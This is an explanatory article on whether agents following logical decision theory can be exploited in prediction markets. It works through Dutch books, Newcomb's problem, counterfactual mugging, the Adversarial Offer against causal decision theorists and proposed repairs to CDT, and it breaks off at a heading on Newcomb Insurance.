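# Can agents using logical decision theory be exploited in prediction markets?

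## Prediction markets, Dutch books and logical decision theories

A prediction market trades shares that pay a fixed sum, here $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. When shares in "it will rain in Oslo on Friday" trade at $0.60, people read the price as a 60% probability of rain. Under logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories of rational choice, an agent should choose the best output for its decision procedure, taking into account every place where someone runs, copies or predicts that procedure. For most trades, this is the same as ordinary profit-seeking. It can differ when another party predicts what the trader will do, or when several traders arrive at their orders by the same reasoning.

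An LDT agent will sometimes take an action that looks like a loss on its own, because the same decision made elsewhere gains more than the action loses. A counterparty might then try to profit from the loss without providing the gain. Whether anyone can do this reliably, and whether an LDT agent can instead profit at other people's expense, depends on the kind of bet, who can predict whom, and which version of LDT the agent follows.

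### How a share makes or loses money

Suppose a trader gives rain a probability p, and a share costs c dollars. If it rains she gains 1 − c. If it stays dry she loses c. Her expected profit per share is

p × (1 − c) − (1 − p) × c = p − c,

her probability minus the price. She should buy when p is above the price and sell when it is below, and a seller expects c − p. At p = 0.70 and c = $0.60, buying earns 10 cents a share on average. (This ignores fees, and assumes that she values each extra dollar equally.) Selling a share at $0.60 amounts to buying "no rain" at $0.40, since the seller keeps the $0.60 and owes $1 only if it rains.

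Prediction markets commonly use either an order book or an automated market maker. In an order book, traders post offers such as "buy 50 shares at up to $0.58", and the exchange matches buyers with sellers whose prices overlap. Whatever one side of a matched trade wins, the other side loses. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and raises it by a formula as people buy, so traders don't have to wait for someone to take the other side. The program's sponsor covers its losses, so traders as a group can profit at the sponsor's expense.

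The formula p − c relies on p being the same whether or not she buys. That assumption is harmless for a bet on rain in Oslo, but not for a bet on "a forecaster predicted yesterday that this trader would buy", because her buying is evidence about that event. Much of decision theory is a dispute over which probability belongs in the formula in such a case.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent might consider $0.60 a fair price both for a share that pays $1 if it rains and for a share that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookie can then sell it one of each for $1.20. Exactly one share will pay out, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If the agent instead priced both shares at $0.40, the bookie could buy one of each from it for $0.80 and collect $1. The agent considers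 each bet fair, with an expected value of zero, but it loses money because its two prices don't sum to $1.

The general result is the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states in terms of betting quotients (the price of a bet divided by the amount at stake). If an agent's quotients break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny each proved a converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists if the quotients obey the axioms. The converse holds only under restrictions, including a finite number of bets, and it does not rule out books that exploit some other fault, such as the way an agent changes its beliefs over time.

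These theorems describe what would happen if the bets were made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent with incoherent prices can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and that a confused or generous bookie might even take the losing side. The theorems show that the agent is vulnerable, but calling the agent irrational requires further argument.

An LDT agent can have coherent probabilities, so the rain example does not apply to it. LDT differs from rival theories in how it uses probabilities to choose actions. Any Dutch book against a coherent LDT agent therefore has to exploit the way the agent chooses. For instance, it could use bets the agent accepts because it expects its copies to accept them too, or bets the agent accepts before some evidence arrives and would have priced differently afterwards.

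### Newcomb's problem and three ways to choose

The standard test case for that step is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only box B, and otherwise left it empty. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever option the agent chooses.

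| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the agent picks the act a that maximises

E[V | ACT = a, OBS = x],

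the average payoff V given that she performs a and has observed x. One-boxing is good evidence that the box is full:

one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy r is above 50.05%, because the expected payoff from one-boxing, r × $1,000,000, is then greater than that from two-boxing, (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

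Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act cannot cause. Its formula is

E[V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x],

where "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's operator for an intervention: set the act by hand, update whatever lies causally downstream of it, and leave everything else alone. The prediction lies in the past, so the probability that box B is full is some number q under either act. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT takes both boxes, whatever q is. A predictor who understands this will usually leave box B empty, and the CDT agent will usually go home with $1,000.

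Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known published member of the LDT family. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put its rule in words: the agent asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical act would. The formula Yudkowsky and Soares give is

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure when she has observed x. The formula looks like CDT's, except that it sets the result of a computation rather than the movement of the agent's hand. It then updates everything that depends on that result, including any accurate forecast of it. In Newcomb's problem, this gives an expected payoff of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT, so an FDT agent takes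 one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the dependence with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but anyone who imagined the sum coming out differently would imagine it differing on both. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation "subjunctive dependence". When it links two choices because both come from the same or similar reasoning, the plainer name is logical correlation.

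EDT and FDT agree about the boxes but disagree about correlations that don't come from anyone's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, and so does FDT, since the lesion does not model anyone's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call the example badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it, but the contrast carries over to trading. If buyers of a share tend to win only because some background trait makes people both lucky and eager to buy, EDT may count that correlation as a reason to buy, while FDT and CDT will not.

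The three theories define p in the profit formula differently. EDT uses the probability of the event given that the agent buys. CDT uses the probability the event would have if she bought, holding fixed everything her purchase doesn't causally affect. FDT uses the probability the event would have if her decision procedure output "buy".

Some of these verdicts depend on how the prediction is made. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who flips a coin. On tails she simulates the agent and uses the result as her prediction, and on heads she fills the box at random, which makes her 75% reliable. If she instead simulates the agent 80% of the time, she is 90% reliable. But the agent might then wonder whether it is the simulation. If it is, its choice determines whether the box is filled, and a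 CDT agent who gives that possibility enough weight will take one box. With a predictor who always simulates, and even odds on being the simulated agent, Cooper and colleagues put the causal advantage of one-boxing at $499,500. CDT's usual two-boxing verdict assumes that the agent is sure it is not the simulation.

FDT's verdict also depends on details, and is disputed. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT on a version of Newcomb's problem meant to be realistic. It moves in steps from smoking-lesion cases to the standard problem and asks at which step a critic of CDT would stop agreeing with it. It argues that FDT should agree with CDT when a lesion affects the decision rule a person uses, because other people who share the rule are irrelevant to that person's own payoff. The paper also holds that if the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" has any force against CDT, it has as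 much against FDT in the concrete case. This shows that "FDT takes one box" is a claim about predictors who track the agent's reasoning, though it does not refute FDT. A forecast that merely correlates with the agent's choice, through her age or her genes, may give her no reason to leave the $1,000.

### Choosing before or after the evidence

Traders act on evidence, and LDT's variants differ in how they use it. The ordinary method, which both EDT and CDT follow, is to update the probabilities on the observation and then pick the act that looks best. An updateless agent instead picks the policy, meaning a rule that says what to do after each possible observation, that looks best from her prior (the probabilities she held before seeing anything). She then does what that policy says for the observation she got. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) writes the choice of policy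 as a calculation that scores every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. This calculation needs no input, and the agent looks up her output when the input arrives.

An updateless agent still responds to what she sees. In his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai, who invented the updateless approach, has the agent forecast balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white. Her best policy is to quote the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after one red draw. A trader following this policy would then buy "the next ball is red" below about $0.44 and sell above it, just as a trader who conditions would. The two methods agree here because what she does after a red draw doesn't affect what she earns after a white one.

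Conditioning on an observation before choosing and choosing a policy from the prior lead to different actions when a payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. In the version of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it if she expects the agent to leave the other box's $1,000 behind on seeing B full. An agent who conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes. EDT does this as readily as CDT, because once the agent has seen the money, one-boxing provides no further evidence that it is there. From the prior, with the 90% predictor, the policy "one box if full, both if empty" is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, while always taking both is worth $101,000. FDT follows the first policy, so it leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million.

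A harder case is counterfactual mugging, which Dai works through as a short program. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays out $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With a 90% reliable predictor, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $4,450

before the toss, and the policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500. The updateless agent pays. An LDT agent who conditions on heads first knows that the $10,000 is out of reach, sees only the $100, and refuses. Both may accept everything LDT teaches about predictors and copies. They differ only in the order of two operations, and one of them is $100 poorer in the heads branch.

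EDT and CDT agents also refuse to pay once they have seen heads, although both would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the EDT agent will agree at any point before she learns how the coin fell, but the CDT agent must get the offer before the predictor scans her, because after that her promise can no longer cause the prediction. If an agent would commit to one action beforehand but take another afterwards, a bookie who can trade with her at both times has a chance to exploit her. Updateless agents are designed to act as they would have committed to beforehand, so they make some payments that look pointless once the evidence is in.

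However, "before the evidence" is not always a well-defined moment. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent choosing her policy at any later time would still choose two-boxing. They avoid this problem by using an evidential standard for the best advance policy. An updateless agent also needs a prior to start from, and the best policy can depend on which prior it uses.

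### Why every verdict needs a named variant

LDT has no agreed formal definition. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft sympathetic to the approach, describes a family of proposals with no clear leader. These are the members that matter most for betting:

| Variant | Chooses | Conditions on evidence first? | How it works out what a different output would change |
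|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless decision theory | An act | Yes | A causal graph with extra nodes for the results of computations |
| Updateless decision theory 1.0 | An act | No | Conditional probability, extended to uncertain logical facts |
| Updateless decision theory 1.1 | A policy | No | As in 1.0 |
| FDT, formula given above | An act | No | An intervention on a graph that includes logical facts |
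| FDT, policy version | A policy | No | Left open |

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) is the oldest full-length treatment of a logical decision theory. In an older draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares present FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of Dai's theory. Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal-style graphs, according to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong.

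The column on acts and policies can matter even when no evidence is at stake. LessWrong gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of her, shown the other side of the coin, would have chosen differently. Version 1.0 considers one observation at a time, so if its prior says that the other-side self takes $10, it takes $10 too. Version 1.1 compares whole policies and always gets $20. In their 2017 paper Yudkowsky and Soares also say they prefer to let FDT choose among policies, though the difference does not affect the problems they treat there. The policy version, in Arbital's notation, is

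Q(s) = [ the policy π that maximises Σ U(o) × P(Q = π ▷ o) ] applied to s,

where Q is the agent's algorithm, s is what she observes, U(o) is the value of outcome o, and the last term is the probability of o on the supposition that Q outputs π.

The logical counterfactual that the small triangle stands for has no satisfactory general definition. A deterministic algorithm has only one output on a given input, so supposing that it gave another is a contradiction. FDT sidesteps this by taking the graph G as given, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory method for drawing G from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Dai's later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still lists the definition of logical conditionals and counterfactuals as unsolved, and Dai doubts that the updateless approach is even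 on the right track. Some restricted versions of the theory can be run as programs. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes agents that reason by formal proof about each other's source code and can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without falling into an infinite loop.

CDT and EDT are not fully specified either. CDT has several versions, one for each account of causation, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still aims to define both theories unambiguously. But LDT's ambiguity matters more for betting, because its formulas take as an input how strongly two traders' decisions depend on each other, and that number can determine whether a bet is good or terrible. Anyone arguing that LDT loses money in some market has to specify which variant they mean, whether that variant conditions on the evidence, and which traders' choices depend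 on each other.

### Sure loss, expected loss and forgone gain

An agent suffers a sure loss if she ends with less in every outcome than she would have had by declining every bet, as did the agent who paid $1.20 for a rain share and a no-rain share. She suffers an expected loss if, judged before any evidence arrives, she ends with less on average than she would have had by declining. For example, someone who pays $0.60 for a share in a fair coin landing heads may win, but loses an average of $0.10 per share. She forgoes a gain if she ends with at least as much as she would have had by declining, but less than some other available choice would have paid.

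An agent is exploited only if she loses money, either for certain or in expectation. A CDT agent who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 has missed a likely million, but she has not been exploited, because she is still $1,000 richer. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, explain why a stricter standard would be unfair. For any decision theory X, someone can invent a problem that pays people simply for using a rival theory Y, so no theory can earn the most in every problem. But such a problem gives no general recipe for making a follower of X lose money when she could have walked away without losing any. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the same point applies to their own theory, FDT. A mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone she expects to two-box will leave FDT agents poorer than CDT agents, and the two do not think this counts against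 FDT.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also give a practical reason to focus on voluntary losses: whoever stands to collect the money has a motive to create the situation. Nobody expects to meet Newcomb's predictor, so a philosopher might grant that two-boxing is a mistake and still keep CDT. Newcomb's problem also doesn't produce a voluntary loss, because a CDT agent who foresees an empty box will not pay more than $1,000 to play. They therefore constructed the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller who can predict a CDT buyer sells him boxes that lose him money on average.

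Decision theories disagree about what an agent should expect, so a claim of expected loss must specify whose expectation it uses. A CDT buyer may compute a positive expected profit on a purchase that an onlooker who knows the predictor's record expects to lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore regard a sure loss as more convincing evidence. The fair measure of expected loss is the onlooker's expectation, which is the average result for agents who choose this way over many runs of the same set-up, with the predictor as reliable as stated. The comparison with declining is usually easier, because all the theories agree that a trader who places no order normally keeps the money she came with, whatever anybody predicted.

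By this standard, the updateless agent who pays $100 in counterfactual mugging has not been exploited. She averages $4,450, while an agent who refuses averages $500, and on tails she usually collects $10,000. A critic who starts counting after the coin has landed heads sees her give away $100 for nothing. The agent and the critic agree on the payoffs but disagree about when to start counting.

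## Bets against someone who can predict the trader

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, and asks $1 for either. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 holds money, and if she expected him to buy neither, both do. He knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that he cares only about his average winnings and has no coin or other random device whose result she can't foresee.

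Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. He pays $1 and gets back an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so his expected loss is $0.25.

### Why the box looks like a bargain to a CDT buyer

Nothing the buyer does now can affect yesterday's prediction. Under CDT he therefore asks how likely each box is to hold money, without taking into account which one he is about to buy. Let p1, p2 and p0 be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. Then

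P(money in B1) = p0 + p2
P(money in B2) = p0 + p1.

The three probabilities sum to 1, so these two sum to 1 + p0. At least one of them must be 1/2 or more, and the buyer expects a profit of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box. Declining earns nothing, so he buys.

This holds whatever his probabilities are. If he becomes convinced that she predicted B1, he prefers B2. Once he has paid, he can condition on his purchase, and he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. He knows before he buys the box that he will regret it.

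An EDT buyer uses the probability that a box holds money given that he buys it. That probability is 25% for either box, so he expects to lose $0.25 and declines. An FDT buyer considers what would happen if her decision procedure output "buy B1". If the seller works from an accurate model of that procedure, the model would usually have output "buy B1" too, and the seller would have left the box empty. She therefore also expects to lose $0.25 and declines. Oesterheld and Conitzer count the theory of Levinstein and Soares among those that refuse the boxes.

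Stuart Armstrong makes a similar argument with a repeated game in *CDT going bonkers forever*. In each round, the player says "zero", "one" or "leave". If the player says a number and a predictor called Omega foresaw it, the player loses 1 unit of utility and plays again. If Omega got it wrong, the player gains 3 and the game ends. A CDT player always thinks one of the two numbers has at least a 50% chance of differing from the prediction, so he values another round at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 or more. Against a near-perfect predictor, he keeps losing. Even if he accepts that Omega foresaw his last thousand answers, his probabilities for the next prediction still sum to 1, so saying one of the numbers still has a positive expected value. He would stop if he came to suspect that Omega was cheating by changing the prediction after he spoke, because he would then expect his answer to cause his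 loss.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) includes a similar money pump in its survey of weaknesses that a very capable AI system might have without performing any worse in ordinary situations.

### How little accuracy the seller needs

Suppose the seller correctly predicts which box a CDT buyer will take with probability a, and puts M dollars, instead of $3, in each box she expects him not to buy. He is sure to buy one if M/2 is more than the $1 price, that is, if M is above $2. She profits on average if her expected payout, (1 − a) × M, is less than the $1 he pays. Any prize between $2 and 1/(1 − a) dollars therefore works, and such a prize exists whenever a is above one half, the accuracy she would get by guessing between the boxes at random.

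| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example prize | Least the CDT buyer expects to gain | What he loses on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | $2.20 | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $0.70 |

At 51% accuracy, the seller earns only about a cent per sale, so she would need many customers to make much money. If she overestimates her accuracy, she loses money. With the original $3 prize, she pays out an average of $1.50 for every dollar she takes in from a buyer whose choice she can't predict at all.

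### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses money only on average, and he and the seller disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step before the sale that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will accept this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will choose on Tuesday.

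On Monday, a CDT buyer treats his own Tuesday choice like any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that whichever one he buys has only a 25% chance of holding money. He expects to lose $0.25 on average on Tuesday, so he pays the $0.20 to avoid that loss. He ends up $0.20 poorer in every outcome, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Paying on Monday makes sense for the trader, given what he will do on Tuesday. An EDT agent who knew that he would be following CDT by Tuesday would pay as well. The seller should even hope that the trader refuses to pay to cancel, because she would make an average of $0.25 from the sale. The sure loss is possible because the trader expects to buy on Tuesday. An EDT or LDT agent who will decline the boxes on Tuesday has no reason to pay anything on Monday.

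More simply, the seller could sell the buyer a box and then charge him a small fee to undo the purchase, which he already regrets. This might not work, because a buyer who foresees the refund may never buy the box. In a true Dutch book, the seller should also arguably know no more than the buyer, so Oesterheld and Conitzer let a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling the seller what is in them.

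A causalist can reply that a theory may reasonably give different advice at different times, as CDT does before and after the scan in Newcomb's problem, and EDT does before and after the agent looks into transparent boxes. But the scan ends the agent's influence over the prediction, and she learns what is in the transparent boxes by looking. Between Monday and Tuesday the CDT buyer learns nothing about the boxes and loses no influence over them. His valuation changes only because a future choice has become a present one. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this change much harder to excuse, though they also say that philosophers need to do more work on what multi-step cases can prove.

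Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes a parallel case in which the agent loses no money. She can enter Room 1 and collect $35, or enter Room 2 and choose between an envelope with $40 and two boxes that a predictor has filled to frustrate her. If he expected her to take one box, that box is empty and the other holds $100. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box holds $50. In Room 2, a CDT agent would always value at least one box at $50 or more, so she would leave the envelope. But if the predictor is 90% accurate and his errors divide evenly between the other two options, the box she takes would pay only $7.50 on average. She foresees this and takes the $35 in Room 1, which is $5 less than she could have had from the envelope.

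### Can the buyer make himself unpredictable?

The scheme works against a CDT buyer who is even slightly predictable, and people usually are. This weakens the simplest defence of CDT, which is that nobody could predict a buyer well enough to run the scheme. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where most players fall into patterns. They mention an online bot that by October 2020 had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds, with 61% more wins than losses. Suppose an opponent pays a CDT player $11 when the player wins and collects $10 when the player loses. Whatever the player believes about the opponent's next move, he expects to gain at least $0.33 from at least one of his three moves. If he wins 30% of rounds and loses 40%, he loses an average of $0.70 a round.

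A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can run it to see which box it buys. Anyone who defends CDT by arguing that its agents can't be predicted would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, a position Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

Radford Neal develops the most detailed version of the unpredictability defence in *When to take one box, when to take two*. He considers Newcomb insurance, a variant of Newcomb's problem with a side bet on the prediction, where leaning towards either choice makes the other look better. Neal imagines a participant with a button that switches the tentative choice between one box and two, and a timer that fixes the choice at a moment the participant can't judge exactly. A participant who follows CDT keeps switching, so the final choice depends on small distractions that affect the timing, such as a passing thought about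 dinner. Neal concludes that CDT deliberation is itself a way of randomising, and that a problem which forbids randomising in effect forbids CDT. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

If the argument does extend to human CDT buyers, they would be safe, and would make money from a seller who filled the boxes anyway. But the argument requires that the buyer really does keep switching until the end. A buyer who changes his mind three times, loses patience and takes the left box is as predictable as any other habitual player. The argument also doesn't apply to a program that runs the same way every time.

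The buyer could also toss a coin. If the seller can't predict how it lands, the box the buyer picks holds $3 at least half the time, and he gains at least $0.50 on average. An EDT or LDT agent would strictly prefer tossing the coin to picking a box directly. A CDT agent would at most be indifferent, because he values a random choice at the average of the values he gives to the two boxes, which can't be higher than the value of the better one. If he breaks ties alphabetically, he will never toss the coin. The seller can also remove the tie by always leaving an extra cent in B1.

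Some CDT agents randomise whenever they are indifferent, so the seller needs a different scheme for them. She fills the boxes as usual, then empties them if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT buyer picks a box directly and loses $0.25 on average. Leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss may not work, because a buyer who expects to toss a coin may also expect empty boxes and decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that observing a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a deliberate choice.

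How well randomising protects CDT therefore depends on what the other party can foresee. The blog post *Dicing with death*, by a self-described friend of CDT, discusses a case from Arif Ahmed in which a man must go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, and Death waits in whichever city she predicted he would choose. He can pay a small fee d to let an unpredictable coin decide. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. If Death can foresee neither the coin nor how the man's indecision will resolve, a CDT agent stays undecided and averages 5, while an EDT agent may pay for the coin and average 5 − d. If Death can foresee how the indecision will resolve but not the coin, the man averages 0 by staying undecided and 5 − d by paying for the coin. The blogger argues that CDT does not really endorse indecision in this second case, because no choice and no state of indecision is stable. He suggests that decision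 theory may have nothing to say there, or may need a further rule, but neither suggestion helps a trader decide whether to place an order or walk away.

### Do such cases matter?

A causalist might accept all of this and still hold that CDT was never meant for such situations, so they are an unfair test of it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists use to show what is distinctive about CDT. They also want a theory that can advise predictable agents, including computer programs. A commenter on *CDT going bonkers forever* argues that Newcomb-like situations are the norm, since people constantly act on what they expect others to do. People do often predict each other, but it is less clear that many of them meet someone who predicts them and also controls a hidden payoff.

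Causalists could also accept that they lose these bets but deny that this shows any irrationality. This position is consistent, but Dutch books are among the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility, the rule on which CDT is built. A causalist who uses Dutch books to defend that rule needs a reason to dismiss the one a predictor can make against CDT.

### Amending CDT

Many causalists would rather repair CDT than accept the loss. One proposal requires a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that CDT would still favour it once the agent knew he was going to make it. Two-boxing passes this test in Newcomb's problem, but none of the buyer's three options passes it in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller's errors divide evenly between the two options the buyer doesn't choose. If he knows he will buy B1, he gives B2 an 87.5% chance of holding $3 and expects a net gain of $1.625 from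 buying it instead. If he knows he will decline, he expects the same gain from buying either box. A 50–50 coin toss between the boxes is ratifiable if the seller can't foresee the toss or its result, but not if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss.

Solomon (2025) makes another proposal in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applying Lara Buchak's rule for risk-averse choice to Spencer's envelope and boxes. The rule starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced probability of doing at least that well. Solomon's example reduces the probability by squaring it. An agent who gives 50% to the prediction "envelope" and 25% to each box then values either box at $31.25 and takes the $40 envelope. Solomon also shows that longer deliberation alone doesn't help, because leaning towards the envelope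 makes the boxes look better.

The same squared rule gives only partial protection in the Adversarial Offer. It counts a 50% chance as 25%, so if the prize is M, the buyer values the better box at 0.25 × M or more, minus its $1 price. The buyer is therefore sure to buy only if M is above $4. A seller who is right 75% of the time can't profit by offering that much, but one who is right 80% of the time can offer $4.50. The buyer then values the better box at $0.125 or more after the price, and loses $0.10 on average. Squaring the probabilities raises the accuracy the seller needs from just over 50% to just over 75%, and a more cautious rule would raise it further.

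A causalist could also choose a whole policy on Monday and stick to it. "Buy nothing on either day" is better than "pay to cancel" whatever the boxes contain, so this buyer keeps his $0.20. But he still buys a box when given the one-day offer, and loses money on average. Committing to a policy also makes his choices depend on irrelevant earlier ones. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he sets his policy at his first decision, he takes only one box on Saturday because he had a decision to make about a peppermint before the scan.

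The most successful repair lets the buyer hold several sets of probabilities at once and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. B1 is probably empty under one set and B2 is probably empty under another, so neither box looks worth $1 and he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every set. However, he sometimes refuses both of two complementary bets, which some philosophers consider irrational. A trader can therefore escape this particular seller without adopting EDT or LDT, or even giving up two-boxing.

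### A bookmaker with many similar customers

A bookmaker may be able to exploit CDT agents without predicting them, if enough of them think alike. An answer to the forum question *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* outlines a game for a large group of such agents. Each chooses "Sensible", which pays $1, or "Exceptional", which pays nothing. Everyone who chose the more popular option then pays the bookmaker $2, and everyone who chose the less popular one receives $2.

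Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability q that most of the others will choose Sensible, and ignores the tiny effect of his own vote. His expected payoffs are

Sensible: 1 − 2q + 2(1 − q) = 3 − 4q
Exceptional: 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2.

Sensible and Exceptional are each worth $0.50 at q = 5/8, and at any other q one of them is worth more, so a CDT agent would join the game even if he were free to stay out. But agents who reason alike arrive at similar values of q and make the same choice. Each loses $1 if they all choose Sensible and $2 if they all choose Exceptional. An EDT or LDT agent who knows that the others reason as she does expects one of those two results, so she stays out if she can. If she can't, she chooses Sensible and loses $1 rather than $2.

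The bookmaker's profit depends on how many of her customers make the same choice. She makes money if more than two thirds of them choose Sensible or more than 60% choose Exceptional. In between, she loses money, up to about $0.50 per customer near an even split. The answer's author thinks repeated losses might eventually push the agents towards such a split, but that the bookmaker would have made a lot of money by then.

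### The offer as a market quote

The Adversarial Offer can be restated as a trade in shares by dividing every amount by three. A dealer predicts which of two shares, if either, a trader will buy, seals the prediction, and offers him each share for about $0.33. A share pays $1 unless the dealer predicted that he would buy it. A CDT trader thinks at least one of the shares has a 0.50 or higher probability of paying, so he expects to profit by buying it. If the dealer's predictions are 75% accurate, an EDT or LDT trader expects any share he buys to pay with a probability of only 0.25, so he declines. A dealer with accuracy a can profit from the CDT trader at any price between $(1 − a) and $0.50.

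The shares can also be about something other than the forecast. Suppose the dealer knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and can guess which side the trader would take on each. She shows him only the questions she expects him to get wrong, and offers to sell him one share of either Yes or No for $0.40. His probabilities for Yes and No sum to 1, so he values at least one of the shares at $0.50 or more. If her guesses about him are right 75% of the time, he wins 25% of these bets and loses an average of $0.15 per share.

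She couldn't keep offering these prices on an open exchange. Anyone could buy a Yes and a No share together for $0.80 and collect $1, which would push the prices up until they summed to about $1. So she has to deal privately and limit each customer to one share. But prices that sum to $1 don't protect the trader she has modelled. With both shares at $0.50, a CDT trader who thinks one is even slightly more likely to pay out still buys it, and now loses an average of $0.25.

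An LDT trader refuses these quotes if the dealer's forecast depends on how she reasons. But the dealer might instead use sales records, sorting people into categories and assuming that each will buy what similar people bought before. A trader who knows her category and its record can work out the forecast and buy the other share. An EDT trader who doesn't know them still declines, but it is unclear what FDT recommends in that case. Neal raises the same doubt about Newcomb's problem. FDT might treat the forecast as independent of the trader's decision procedure, in which case she does the same calculation as a CDT trader, buys and loses. Or she might have to imagine that past customers, who also had some decision procedure, would have chosen differently too. She then declines, though Neal finds this reading far-fetched.

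Even when the dependence is clear, an LDT trader's refusal protects her only from this scheme. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) points out that for almost any two decision theories, one can construct cases where one theory does better on average than the other, and describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. The LDT trader is safe from the dealer because she treats her choice as linked to the forecast, so a bookie who wants her money would have to find a losing bet that this same link makes her accept.

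## Side bets on whether a prediction was right

If someone has predicted a trader's choice, other people can offer her shares in "the prediction was right". Trading them is a side bet on her own decision. This bet can change which choice is best, because the payoffs from the shares and from the boxes in Newcomb's problem both depend on the same prediction. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, built such a case in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and called it Newcomb Insurance.

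### Newcomb Insurance

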